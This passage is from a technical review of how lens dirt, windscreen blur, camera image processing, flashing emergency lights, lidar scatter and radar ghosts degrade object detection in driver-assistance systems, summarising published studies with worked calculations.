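| Distortion affects only cars that the dirt already hides | 20 |
| The two factors affect cars independently | 28 |
| The losses add up | 30 |
| Each factor weakens cars that the other leaves barely detectable | more than 30 |

The last case is the most dangerous. Suppose the detector reports a car only when its confidence is at least 50%, and its confidence for one car is 80% in the clean image. If each factor lowers that confidence by 20 percentage points, the detector still reports the car with either factor alone (60%) but misses it with both (40%). Testing the factors separately would not have shown a missed detection for this car.

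A later study by some of the same researchers, *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction* (Baris, Li and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to repeating the experiment. It combined an obstructed lens with video compression, which cars may need because their sensors can produce more data than traditional wiring can carry. On clean images, vehicle detection remained stable at compression ratios of up to 70 to 1. With both compression and an obstruction, accuracy fell by between 7% and 90%. Part of that loss must come from the obstruction itself, so the range does not measure the interaction between the two. The results do show that testing compression on clean images reveals little about how well a car with a dirty lens will detect vehicles.

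Baris and colleagues also retrained the detectors on obstructed and compressed images, which improved performance by up to 35%. But retraining cannot recover what an obstruction hides, and the performance loss still reached 90% when the obstruction affected more than 80% of the pixels.

### The windscreen as an extra lens

A forward camera usually sits behind the windscreen, whose curved glass acts as a weak additional lens. Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, simulated the resulting blur from the physics of light. Imperfect glass changes the length of the light's path by slightly different amounts across the camera's aperture. If *W* is the map of these differences, λ the wavelength and *P* the shape of the aperture, the image of a single point of light is

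PSF = |F{*P* · exp(2πi*W*/λ)}|²,

where F is the Fourier transform and PSF stands for point spread function. Spreading each point of a clean photograph according to this function gives the photograph as the camera would take it through the glass. The method agreed sufficiently well with measurements on a real sample windscreen.

The researchers varied the defocus and two orientations of astigmatism, each by up to one wavelength, and ran two models on the blurred images. One was HRNet, a public network that assigns a class to every pixel and was trained on images from a camera on a car's roof, with no windscreen in front of it. The other was a model from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, that detects vehicles, traffic lights and signs, among other tasks. Defocus degraded performance the most. HRNet also became increasingly overconfident, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence.

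The study also tested the measures that the car industry uses to specify windscreens. Carmakers have traditionally limited refractive power, which describes how strongly the glass bends light. Some suppliers now specify how much contrast the glass must preserve at one level of detail. Neither measure reliably predicted how well the networks performed. One reason is that the refractive-power test covers only the horizontal and vertical axes, so it misses astigmatism at an oblique angle. The Strehl ratio, which compares the peak brightness of a blurred point with that of a perfect one, was a much better predictor. A windscreen could therefore meet an established specification and still make the network perform worse.

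Wolf and colleagues used small batches of 20 and 40 images and modelled only telephoto cameras. They left out aberrations that shift the image without blurring it. Such a shift would hardly affect whether a model recognises a car, but a deflection of 0.1 degrees would misplace a car 100 metres away by about 17 centimetres.

### Nineteen degradations of the same street scenes

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test in this line of work. Panoptic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel and separates individual objects, so that two overlapping pedestrians count as two. The researchers applied 19 simulated degradations, most at three severities, to 500 daytime images from Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes.

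They scored the models by panoptic quality, which multiplies how well the outlines fit by how many objects the model gets right:

PQ = (mean overlap of matched objects) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN).

Here TP is the number of correctly found objects, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the area that they cover together. A model that finds eight of ten objects with a mean overlap of 0.8, and invents one, scores 0.8 × 8/(8 + 0.5 + 1), or about 67 on a scale to 100. One of the best models, a version of OneFormer, scored 68.5 on the clean images. Its scores on some of the degraded ones were:

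| Degradation | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.4 | 32.4 | 11.5 |
| Snow | 50.1 | 38.4 | 20.5 |
| Impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels) | 58.0 | 44.6 | 22.7 |
| Defocus blur | 52.6 | 38.6 | 25.6 |
| Droplets on the lens | 38.5 | 42.0 | 31.6 |
| Rain | 60.9 | 54.4 | 36.6 |
| Fog | 65.0 | 63.1 | 59.3 |
| Mud on the lens | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.7 |

Wang and colleagues single out Gaussian noise and droplets as the most harmful factors, but for droplets this is true only at the light setting. At the heavy setting, snow, impulse noise and blur all do more damage. The droplet scores even rise between light and medium, which suggests that the three settings do not form a proper scale of severity.

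The ranking also depends on what counts as "light" and "heavy". Light rain in this benchmark is 50 millimetres per hour, whereas Chan and colleagues describe 7 millimetres per hour as heavy. Visibility in its heavy fog is still 150 metres, and many objects in a city street are closer than that. The benchmark therefore cannot show that rain is generally worse than fog. The result for Gaussian noise also needs caution, because the researchers added the noise to finished images, whereas real noise would already have passed through the camera's processing. They acknowledge that the added noise is hard to relate to real driving.

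The comparison between models is more informative because they all received the same images. On clean Cityscapes images, OneFormer scored about 70, and two smaller models, EfficientPS and Panoptic-DeepLab, each scored about 63. With light sensor noise, averaged over four types, OneFormer scored 55.7, EfficientPS 28.1 and Panoptic-DeepLab 14.6. Two models that score almost the same on clean images can therefore differ by about a factor of two on noisy ones.

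Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to vision transformers, networks that relate distant parts of an image. But OneFormer has 4.7 to 8 times as many parameters as the small Panoptic-DeepLab, and OneFormer's best versions use ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. Size, training or design could each explain the difference.

A model cannot do well at this task without using the camera images, because it has to outline the objects in them. A nearly constant score, as with mud, therefore means the model tolerates the degradation, at least as simulated. The same inference would be unsafe for a model that outputs only steering and speed.

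### Predicting the loss from the image

If a simple measure of image quality predicted these losses, engineers could assess a camera without running every model on its images. Wang and colleagues compared eight such measures with the panoptic scores. The best were LPIPS, which estimates how different the degraded image looks from the original, and CW-SSIM, which compares the structure of the two images. Their absolute correlations with OneFormer's score were 0.979 and 0.975, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In snow, for example, CW-SSIM fell from 0.738 to 0.529 as panoptic quality fell from 51.2 to 18.3.

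The widely used peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), based on the average difference in pixel values, did less well, with a correlation of 0.813. For example, strong light changes almost every pixel, which gives a very low PSNR, but it leaves most edges intact, and the model still scored 63.9 at the heavy setting. *What does perfect data mean in the machine learning era* (Donzella, 2025) also reports that PSNR correlates very poorly with vehicle detection, and warns that images that look better to people may be worse for a network.

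LPIPS and CW-SSIM predict OneFormer's score well in the benchmark, but they cannot detect degradation on the road because they need the clean original for comparison, and a car in a snowstorm has no clean version of what its camera sees. The two measures that need no original, NIQE and BRISQUE, had much weaker correlations with OneFormer's score, with absolute values of 0.57 and 0.66.

### Dust inside the camera

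A speck of dust trapped on the image sensor during manufacture casts a small shadow, called a blemish, on every image. In *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024) asked how large and dark a blemish must be before the manufacturer should scrap the camera. The study came from the car supplier Valeo and a technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany. The researchers trained the detector YOLOv5m only on clean images so that it would not learn to ignore blemishes.

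In a worst-case test, the researchers placed a simulated blemish on every object. Blemishes up to 10 pixels wide made no noticeable difference. At 50 pixels, a blemish that darkened the image by at most 10% had almost no effect, but one that darkened it by 90% raised the share of missed objects by 12.8 percentage points. For cars, they estimate that this would raise the share missed from 30% to about 43%. The largest objects in the image, which are usually the closest, were hardly affected.

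Scattering dark blemishes at random over 1% of the image made the detector miss at most about one more object in a hundred. The paper's coverage figures may be unreliable, because its example of 0.01% coverage is 9,216 pixels in a 1,280 by 720 image, which is 1%.

Random placement may also make blemishes look safer than they are. A blemish stays on the same pixels for the life of the camera, but the researchers tested single frames, not video. If two vehicles are on a collision course at steady speeds, the direction from one to the other barely changes. The other vehicle's image therefore stays near the same pixels while it is small, and a badly placed blemish could hide it for many frames in a row.

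Augustine and colleagues expect commercial detectors to handle noise better than YOLOv5m, but they did not test any. Their method is still useful to a manufacturer, because it bases the limit for a hardware defect on the objects a model misses. The manufacturer can repeat the test with a newer model and revise the limit.

### Dirty windscreens and rain in real cars

Nearly all these results come from simulated disturbances, partly because the real ones are hard to control. Donzella reports that experts from industry and universities rated environmental factors such as light and rain as the most critical because they are unpredictable and difficult to reproduce.

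The American motoring organisation AAA tested complete cars with lane keeping and automatic emergency braking. According to AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), a dirty windscreen made little difference and led to no collisions. In simulated rain, the cars collided with the obstacle in 17% of runs at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) and 33% at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h). They also crossed a lane marking in 69% of the lane-keeping runs. The mild effect of dirt agrees with the benchmark's result for mud, although the cars and the type of dirt differed.

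These tests measured the whole car's behaviour. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a study of a production-grade camera and radar, notes that either perception or control logic can reduce a car's performance. A collision in AAA's rain tests could mean that the system missed the obstacle, or that it detected it but braked too late.

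## How exposure, image processing and flashing lights change what a detector sees

Dirt, rain and windscreens alter the light before it reaches the camera chip. The camera then adds its own flaws, because almost every step from light to finished image reduces one flaw and makes another worse.

### From light to finished image

The aperture (the opening in the lens) and the exposure time determine how much light each pixel collects. The aperture's f-number is the focal length divided by the diameter of the opening, so a small f-number means a wide opening. Many chips then read their rows of pixels one after another (rolling readout), so the bottom of the picture shows a slightly later moment than the top.

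Each pixel has a filter that passes only red, green or blue light. The image signal processor (ISP) estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Its noise filter averages neighbouring pixels where it finds no edge. Tone mapping fits the wide range of raw brightness into the 256 levels of an ordinary image, sometimes adjusting each region separately. The ISP sharpens the image by subtracting a blurred copy to isolate the edges, then adding the edges back at greater strength. Finally, compression rounds off fine detail to reduce the amount of data.

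| Step | What improves | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Wider aperture | more light, so less noise | less of the scene is in focus |
| Longer exposure | more light, so less noise | motion blur, saturated highlights |
| Noise filtering | less grain | fine detail disappears |
| Local tone mapping | more contrast in shadows and highlights | noise in flat areas becomes more visible |
| Sharpening | clearer edges | stronger noise, false outlines |
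| Compression | less data to send and store | lost detail, visible block edges |

### Exposure time: noise against blur

The motion blur of an object that crosses the camera's view is roughly

blur in pixels = *p* × *v* × *t*,

where *p* is the number of pixels that cover one metre at the object's distance, *v* is its speed and *t* is the exposure time. Lin, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications*, use a camera with 4,096 pixels across 99 degrees, or about 41 pixels per degree. At 100 metres, one degree spans 1.75 metres, so *p* is about 23.6. A car crossing at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) with an exposure of 30 milliseconds has a blur of 23.6 × 13.9 × 0.03, or 9.8 pixels. At 50 metres, the blur doubles.

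A ten-pixel shift is small for a car that is 116 pixels long in the image, but the camera's own rotation can do more harm. If the vehicle turns at 20 degrees per second, the whole view shifts by 25 pixels during the same exposure, however far away the objects are. This is twice the width of a pedestrian 100 metres away.

Cutting the exposure to 7.5 milliseconds reduces the crossing car's blur to 2.5 pixels, but a dark pixel that would have collected 400 electrons now collects only 100. With the read noise of 5 electrons used earlier, its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 19.4 to 8.9. Short exposures can also miss the light from LED lamps, many of which flicker too fast for people to notice. If a traffic light is lit for 2 milliseconds in every 10, a 1-millisecond exposure misses the light completely 70% of the time, while any exposure longer than 8 milliseconds catches at least part of a pulse.

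Rolling readout adds a distortion that a shorter exposure does not remove. If the chip takes 20 milliseconds to read 2,160 rows, the same car crossing 10 metres away appears to lean by about 13 pixels. At 100 metres, the lean is a small fraction of a pixel.

Lin and colleagues simulated a stop sign in dim light (50 lux) at three sizes and ran the public detector YOLOv5m on the images. When the sign was still, the detector found the largest version, 100 pixels wide, at an exposure of 1 millisecond, but needed 5 milliseconds to find the smallest, 32 pixels wide. Confidence in the small sign stayed high up to about 75 milliseconds, after which the image saturated. When the sign moved at 200 pixels per second, that upper limit dropped to 20 milliseconds. The limit for the large sign fell only slightly, from 84 to 78 milliseconds.

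The paper attributes the small sign's failure to a shift of more than 60 pixels at 30 milliseconds, which would exceed the sign's width. But at 200 pixels per second, the shift in that time is only 6 pixels. The detector's confidence therefore starts to fall when the blur is between an eighth and a fifth of the sign's width, which makes small objects much more sensitive to blur than the paper's explanation suggests. Reading the word "STOP" was even harder, and at 30 milliseconds, text recognition on the small sign failed at a blur of 3 pixels.

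Camera makers usually judge sharpness by how much contrast the image keeps in fine detail, and noise by the signal-to-noise ratio. Neither measure predicted the detector's confidence well, and the sharpness score even rose as the image began to saturate. Two newer measures that combine sharpness and noise tracked the detector's confidence better as exposure changed, but no measure tracked it well as motion blur changed. The simulation covers one kind of object in black and white and assumes that the chip records all rows at once, so its limits in milliseconds do not apply directly to a real car.

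### A smaller aperture, with retraining

*On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon, General Motors, 2025) compares four apertures: a circle at f/1.8, a plus sign at f/2.4, and a vertical and a horizontal slit at f/3.4. The slits admit 28% as much light as the circle. The researchers took about 41,000 computer-generated images of traffic signs and lights, blurred them as each aperture would, and added noise to match four levels of amplification. They trained the small detector YOLOv8n separately for each combination of aperture, amplification level and five splits of the data, producing 80 networks.

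No aperture gave significantly better detection than another, although the plus-shaped one produced sharper images than the circle. Noise had little effect up to an amplification of 40 decibels (a factor of 100) and clearly impaired detection only at 48 decibels (a factor of 250). Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that carmakers might save money by using smaller lenses.

Every network in that study was trained on images with the same blur and noise as its test images, so the result shows what a detector can achieve after retraining. The study did not test whether a detector already in a car would cope with a new lens. The researchers also measured the camera's noise with the lens covered, which leaves out photon noise, the part that matters more when the aperture admits less light. With only five results per combination, the statistical tests could easily miss a small difference.

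### Retuning the image processor

An ISP can have hundreds of settings, and experts usually tune them by eye. In *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, Molloy, Deegan and colleagues (2023) measured how these settings affect detectors. They photographed cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a car park in daylight and kept the raw data of 580 images, with 8,156 labelled objects. They then used a software ISP to produce many versions of each image, varying one of eight processing steps at a time, and ran 14 public detectors on all of them.

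Small departures from the expert's settings did little harm, and larger ones lowered scores gradually. Changes to contrast did the most harm overall, followed by changes to sharpening and noise filtering, while the choice of demosaicing method mattered least. Detection worsened earlier and more for small objects than for large ones. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, was the most robust to changes in colour, sharpening and contrast, although it did not have the highest score.

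Most of the errors that stronger noise filtering added were missed objects. Molloy and colleagues measure each type of error by the points of average precision that a detector would gain if all errors of that type were corrected. As filtering went from none to extreme, this figure for missed objects rose from 17.8 to 21 points for YOLOv5m, and from 24.7 to 39.7 for a version of the detector Faster R-CNN. Heavy filtering blurs away the fine detail that detectors need to find distant objects.

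Over the same range, the detectors' average confidence rose, probably because they missed the difficult objects and still detected the easy ones. If a detector reports five cars at 90% confidence and five at 50%, its average is 70%. If blur then lowers the first five to 85% and makes the detector miss the other five, the average rises to 85%. A degradation detection function that monitored average confidence would wrongly register this as an improvement in the camera's view.

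Molloy and colleagues tested whether training could restore the scores by training Faster R-CNN once on images with the default settings and once with a wide range of extreme settings. The second model did better on small objects throughout, by more than 5% at the most extreme contrast. Under heavy noise filtering, however, both models' scores began to fall at the same setting and fell at the same rate. Varied training can help a model handle unfamiliar contrast but, as with an obstructed lens, it cannot restore lost detail. The paper does not make clear whether the training and test images were separate, so the size of the gain is less certain than the pattern across settings.

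### Images for people and images for networks

Good evidence supports Donzella's warning that images that look better to people may be worse for a network. Molloy and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which a computer adjusted the ISP to maximise a detector's score. In one, Mosleh and colleagues improved average precision by 30% over a manually tuned ISP, and in the other, Robidoux and colleagues improved it by 33% over an expert's settings. In Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues' *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* (2019), sharpening changed the share of pedestrians detected by −3.2% to +14.4%, and adjusting contrast changed it by −10% to +10%. The same type of adjustment can therefore help or harm detection, depending on its strength and the scene.

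In a night-driving example from Donzella, a network that brightens dark images produced a frame that showed more detail to the eye, but a second network that labels each pixel lost some of the objects in it. Using the second network's results to guide the brightening made the picture greenish and less pleasant to look at, but gave better labels.

Video compression formats aim to discard what viewers will not notice. *Video Coding for Neural Object Detection Networks* (Fischer, 2020) compared the VVC format with its predecessor, HEVC. At equal picture quality, VVC needed 22% less data by one standard measure and 25% less by another, but at equal detection performance it saved only 5% to 14%. Switching off two VVC filters that smooth the decoded picture saved a further 6%. This suggests that some of what a modern format does to improve a picture's appearance does not help a detector.

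Moderate compression does little harm in itself. *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception* (2024) cites earlier work that found no significant effect on Faster R-CNN when the quantisation parameter was below 29. This parameter sets how coarsely a format rounds the image, and each increase of six doubles the rounding step. Retraining the detector on compressed images made its precision 15% better than training it on uncompressed ones. The earlier work appears to be *Influence of AVC and HEVC compression on detection of vehicles*, by Chan, Souvalioti and colleagues from Warwick and the chipmaker onsemi.

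Images processed to look good to people can also suit detectors. Most of the 14 detectors that Molloy and colleagues tested did best at or near the settings that an expert had chosen by eye. These detectors had been trained on COCO, a large collection of ordinary photographs, which are processed for human viewers. Hansen and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that networks trained on processed images were up to 12.2% more accurate than networks trained on approximated raw data. However, Donzella reports that detectors working directly on raw colour-filter data can now match the best results.

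These findings are consistent with each other if a detector works best on images that keep the relevant detail and resemble its training data. An image that looks good to people often meets both conditions, but it may not. An update to the camera's image processing can therefore change what the car detects even if the learned model stays the same, so carmakers need to test the model again after each such update.

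### A parked car with flashing lights

The flare from emergency vehicles' flashing lights changes from one frame to the next, unlike the flaws described so far, which stay much the same. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this flare in *PaniCar*. The researchers, mainly from Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the Japanese company Fujitsu, first called the effect "EpileptiCar", and Hope (2024) reported it under that name in *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*. They started from 16 crashes between 2018 and 2021 in which Teslas using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, hit stationary emergency vehicles.

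In the main experiment, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 filmed a white Honda Civic with red and blue lights on its roof. The lights were off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. Feldman and colleagues ran four public detectors on the video: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for three of the detectors it sometimes fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's confidence was 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them.

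The team repeated the test with the cameras of six other driver-assistance products, five of them simple aftermarket devices, and with a smartphone. The swings appeared with every camera but varied in size.

The proposed mechanism is that flare from the lamps spreads over the image of the car, changing its colours and tones. As the lamps brighten and dim, the car looks alternately more and less like the cars in the detector's training data. A frequency analysis found that the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, the same frequency that a light sensor pointed at the lamps recorded. This match supports the proposed mechanism because random noise would not produce it.

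The effect was much worse in darkness, where Faster R-CNN's confidence fell as low as 0.59, compared with 0.95 in full daylight. Longer exposures, the usual remedy for a dark scene, made the confidence fluctuate more. Greater amplification made it fluctuate less, and the frame rate made no difference. Faster R-CNN lost few detections with a set of blue lights, but with a red and blue set its confidence was below 0.4 in about a fifth of the frames.

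### The proposed remedy

Feldman and colleagues propose a system called Caracetamol. One network removes the flare from each frame. A copy of the detector, retrained on night images with artificial emergency lights, then runs on the result. The original detector runs on the untouched frame, and the system merges both detectors' results so that it keeps every original detection. The table shows the average and lowest confidence for cars in real YouTube videos.

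| Processing | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.50 (lowest 0.18) | 0.63 (0.21) | 0.49 (0.20) |
| Flare removal only | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.63 (0.21) | 0.46 (0.18) |
| Retraining only | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.80 (0.48) | 0.40 (0.16) |
| Both | 0.71 (0.59) | 0.81 (0.45) | 0.56 (0.23) |

Flare removal alone did not help any of the three detectors. Faster R-CNN's improvement came almost entirely from retraining, YOLOv3 needed both steps, and SSD gained little from either. Four existing flare-removal methods were no better, even though they improve standard measures of picture quality, which is further evidence that a cleaner picture is not necessarily a better input. With the best of them, Faster R-CNN averaged 0.59, compared with 0.63 on the untouched videos.

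The evaluation measured the detector's confidence when identifying cars but not its false positives, so a detector that had become more confident about everything would also score well. Merging the two detectors' lists of detections also keeps the false alarms of both. The reported speed of 27 to 50 frames per second covers flare removal and one detector, but the full system has to run two.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to cars on the road. The cameras were commercial, but according to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, the researchers did not know whether any carmaker uses the detectors they tested, and most systems may already be protected. Feldman and colleagues also had no access to the video from the 16 crashes. They note that driver distraction was a primary cause, and that it is still unexplained why the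 cars' radar did not prevent the collisions.

The regulator, NHTSA, offered some support, telling the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights in some circumstances. Tesla replied only that its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws did not cover deliberate changes to the environment, which does not address accidental interference.

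### What an average over frames hides

On the YouTube videos, the original Faster R-CNN had an average confidence of 0.63, above a common detection threshold of 0.5. But its confidence typically ranged from 0.21 to 0.94, so the same car could be detected with high confidence in one frame and missed a fraction of a second later. A test that averages single-frame scores would not show this variation, because a detector with a steady confidence of 0.63 would have the same average.

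The timing of the misses also affects the rest of the system, even when the detector's average score is the same. A tracker links detections from frame to frame and drops an object after several misses in a row. Suppose a camera records 30 frames per second, the detector misses a car in 20% of them, and the tracker drops the car after four consecutive misses. If the misses are random and independent, as with sensor noise, the tracker loses the car about once every 26 seconds. If they coincide with a lamp that flashes 1.3 times per second, the detector misses four or five frames in a row at each flash, and the tracker loses the car more than once a second.

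Feldman and colleagues tried three public trackers on the output of Faster R-CNN, and none made up for the lost detections. They used only one 60-second video, and a carmaker's tracker might keep objects for longer after the detector loses them. But it would also keep false objects for longer, which can cause unnecessary braking. Sunlight through roadside trees could flicker at a similar rhythm. Because these artefacts change over time, tests for them need video, and the results should include the lowest confidence and the longest run of missed frames as well as the average.

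## Lidar and radar returns with no object behind them, and unexpected braking

Camera flaws mostly change how real objects look. Lidar and radar can also detect objects that aren't there, because they calculate distance as if every echo had come straight back from something solid. These false returns can make a car brake unnecessarily, but filtering them out can hide a real obstacle.

### False points in lidar data

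When a lidar pulse passes through snow, fog, spray or exhaust, many small particles each scatter a little light back. If enough of this light arrives at once, the lidar records a false point in the air nearby. The particles also weaken the light that travels on, so the echo from a car further away may be too faint to register. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes both effects in bad weather.

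The pattern of false returns depends on the particles. Snowflakes are large enough to give separate echoes, so they produce scattered points. Fog droplets are too small for that, but together they can produce a haze of points close to the sensor. Spray from a lorry's tyres forms a plume that follows the lorry. In cold air, exhaust can condense into a cloud dense enough to resemble a solid object.

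One standard definition of visibility is the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength. If visibility is 50 metres, the echo from a car 25 metres away has crossed 50 metres of fog and is only 5% as strong as in clear air. The echo from a car 50 metres away is only 0.25% as strong. This fits *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019), in which the lidars reached no further than 25 metres when visibility fell below 50 metres.

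Blooming occurs around road signs and number plates, whose coating sends light straight back to its source. The echo is so strong that some of it spreads inside the lidar to neighbouring detector elements. These elements are aimed past the sign but record points at its distance. If these false points extend one degree to each side, a sign 50 metres away appears about 1.7 metres too wide and may merge with a pedestrian beside it in the lidar data.

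Crosstalk occurs when a lidar picks up another lidar's pulse. If that pulse arrives 200 nanoseconds after the lidar sends its own, the lidar records a false point 30 metres away. Two lidars usually fire at unrelated times, so the delay keeps changing and the false points scatter over many distances.

### Where a radar ghost appears

Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, and surfaces that are smooth on that scale act as mirrors. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) includes ghost detections caused by reflections from building walls, metal containers, parked cars, a kerb and a guard rail.

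Suppose a car is 30 metres straight ahead of the radar, and a guard rail runs parallel to the road 5 metres to the right. The car's mirror image in the rail is 10 metres to the right of the car, and √(30² + 10²), or 31.6 metres, from the radar. The path from the radar to the car via the rail is the same length. The radar calculates an object's distance as half the length of the round trip, and its direction from the angle at which the echo arrives.

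| Path of the signal | Distance | Direction | What appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, car, radar | 30.0 m | straight ahead | the real car |
| Radar, rail, car, radar | 30.8 m | straight ahead | a ghost 0.8 m further away than the car |
| Radar, car, rail, radar | 30.8 m | 18.4° to the right | a ghost beyond the rail |
| Radar, rail, car, rail, radar | 31.6 m | 18.4° to the right | a ghost at the mirror image |

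The mirror image moves forward at the same speed as the car, so the system cannot identify it as a ghost by its speed. On a straight road, the system could discard everything beyond the rail, but on a bend that area can lie directly ahead, and a system that misjudges the curve may place the ghost in its own lane.

Moving objects produce more ghosts than stationary ones. Few other echoes share their speed, so they exceed the radar's CFAR threshold more easily.

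### Detectors in real fog and snow

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland with cameras, two lidars and a radar. They labelled about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 metres) and 4,000 in snow or rain. They also recorded in a fog chamber at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres. The dataset is often called DENSE, after the European project that funded it.

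Heavy weather is too rare to provide enough training data, so the researchers trained their detectors only on frames recorded in clear weather. The table shows average precision for cars on the road at the easiest of three difficulty levels.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 73.5 | 68.4 | 29.0 | 67.5 |
| Camera only | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 84.3 |
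| Radar only | 10.3 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| All sensors, combined at the start | 86.1 | 88.0 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| All sensors, combined at the end | 87.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 85.5 |
| All sensors, weighted by entropy | 89.8 | 90.5 | 87.7 | 89.0 |

The scenes differed between weather conditions, and with fewer vehicles on the road, fewer hid one another, so the camera's score does not show that fog helps cameras. Comparing detectors within one column is safer. The radar's scores were low because it reported at most 100 targets at a time and had a coarse angular resolution, not because of fog.

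In dense fog, the two simpler fusion models scored 10 to 14 points lower than the camera-only model, because they had learned in clear weather that an object in the camera image also appears in the lidar data. This does not hold in fog.

The last model in the table calculates entropy, a measure of how varied the readings are, for each small patch of each sensor's data. It gives less weight to patches with little variety, such as those where fog has washed out the image. During training, the researchers switched off sensors at random so that the model would not depend on any one of them.

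In dense fog, this model only matched the camera alone on the easiest cars, although it also used lidar, radar and a gated camera (an infrared camera with its own flash). On moderately difficult cars, it scored 81.5, compared with 78.3 for the camera alone. Part of the benefit was therefore that poor lidar data did less harm. Entropy is also an imperfect guide, because a patch of scattered false points can be as varied as one that shows a real object.

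Average precision combines missed cars and false detections into one score, so these results do not show how often fog would make a car brake for an object that isn't there. The radar studies count the two errors separately.

### How often ghosts fool a learned model

In *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020), Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues used 100 recordings of a pedestrian or cyclist moving near a reflecting surface. They trained PointNet++, a neural network for point clouds, to separate radar points on real road users from the background.

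The network missed 3.2% of the points on real road users. It also misclassified 7,668 other points as road users, but only 603 of these were ghost points, which is about 7% of all labelled ghost points. When the network also had to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, it classified 1,268 ghost points, or about 16%, as real.

These figures understate the problem because the labels covered only ghosts at the mirror-image position. The network often reported other ghosts as real too, and the researchers later labelled those by hand. In the 2021 study, which counted whole objects instead of points, ghosts caused 36% to 59% of the false positives, depending on the detector and the task. The most troublesome ghosts were in the same direction as the real object but slightly further away, like the one 0.8 metres beyond the car in the example. The researchers had chosen places that produce ghosts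 and kept the test car stationary, so ghosts probably cause a smaller share of false positives in ordinary driving.

The 2021 study also found that removing the radar's speed measurements lowered the network's combined score for precision and recall on real road users from about 95% to about 60%. The network therefore separates people from the background largely by their movement, and it may miss a pedestrian who is standing still.

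### Removing false returns first

One remedy is to filter out false returns before the detector runs. In the 2020 study, a network trained only to find ghosts recognised 73% of the ghost points, but as a filter it would also have removed 2,248 points on real road users, about 2% of such points. A network trained on both ghosts and real road users recognised 56% of the ghost points and mislabelled 953 real ones, about 1%.

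A loss of 2% does little harm if it is spread evenly. But a distant pedestrian may have only a few points, and the detectors in the 2021 study discarded any object with fewer than three.

Training the detector itself to recognise ghosts can also make it worse at recognising real road users. When the 2020 network had to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, adding ghost labels cut the ghost points reported as real from 1,268 to 658, but the share of cyclist points it missed rose from 2.3% to 5.8%, probably in part because it confused more cyclists with pedestrians. In the 2021 study, adding a ghost class lowered average precision for real road users from 87.0 to 80.4 with one detector and from 86.9 to 78.4 with another.

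Filters that remove snow from lidar data can also remove real objects. Snowflakes tend to produce isolated points, so a simple filter might delete every point that has no neighbour within 30 centimetres. One of the lidars used for DENSE has scan lines 0.4 degrees apart, which is 35 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. At that distance, the filter would delete a post that receives one point per line. Widening the search radius with distance would keep the post, but also more of the distant snow.

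The gated camera used for DENSE keeps some false returns out of the data. It emits a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter only after the light scattered by nearby fog has passed. Used alone, the camera scored 77.1 for the easiest cars in clear weather and 75.2 in dense fog, while the lidar's score fell by 44 points between the same conditions.

He and colleagues restore missing lidar data instead of deleting false data. Their system removes the effects of weather from the camera image, detects objects in it, and uses these detections to fill in the missing lidar points. They report better detection in bad weather on simulated and real data. If the camera detector falsely detects an object, however, the restoration may add lidar points that seem to confirm it.

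Some ghost returns are useful. Radar waves that bounce off the road under a car can reveal another car hidden in front of it, and a reflection from a wall can reveal a cyclist who is still around the corner. A filter that deletes every indirect return would discard these early warnings.

### The detection threshold

Raising a radar's detection threshold reduces phantom objects but makes the radar miss more real ones. If the radar reports a target wherever the signal exceeds *T* times the average noise, then under a standard noise model, a cell that contains only noise exceeds the threshold with probability e^(−*T*). For a cell with an object whose fluctuating echo is on average *S* times as strong as the noise, the probability is e^(−*T*/(1+*S*)).

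The table assumes a map of 100,000 cells, a pedestrian with *S* = 10, a lorry with *S* = 50 and a ghost of the lorry with *S* = 20.

| Threshold *T* | False targets from noise, per frame | Ghost reported | Lorry missed | Pedestrian missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
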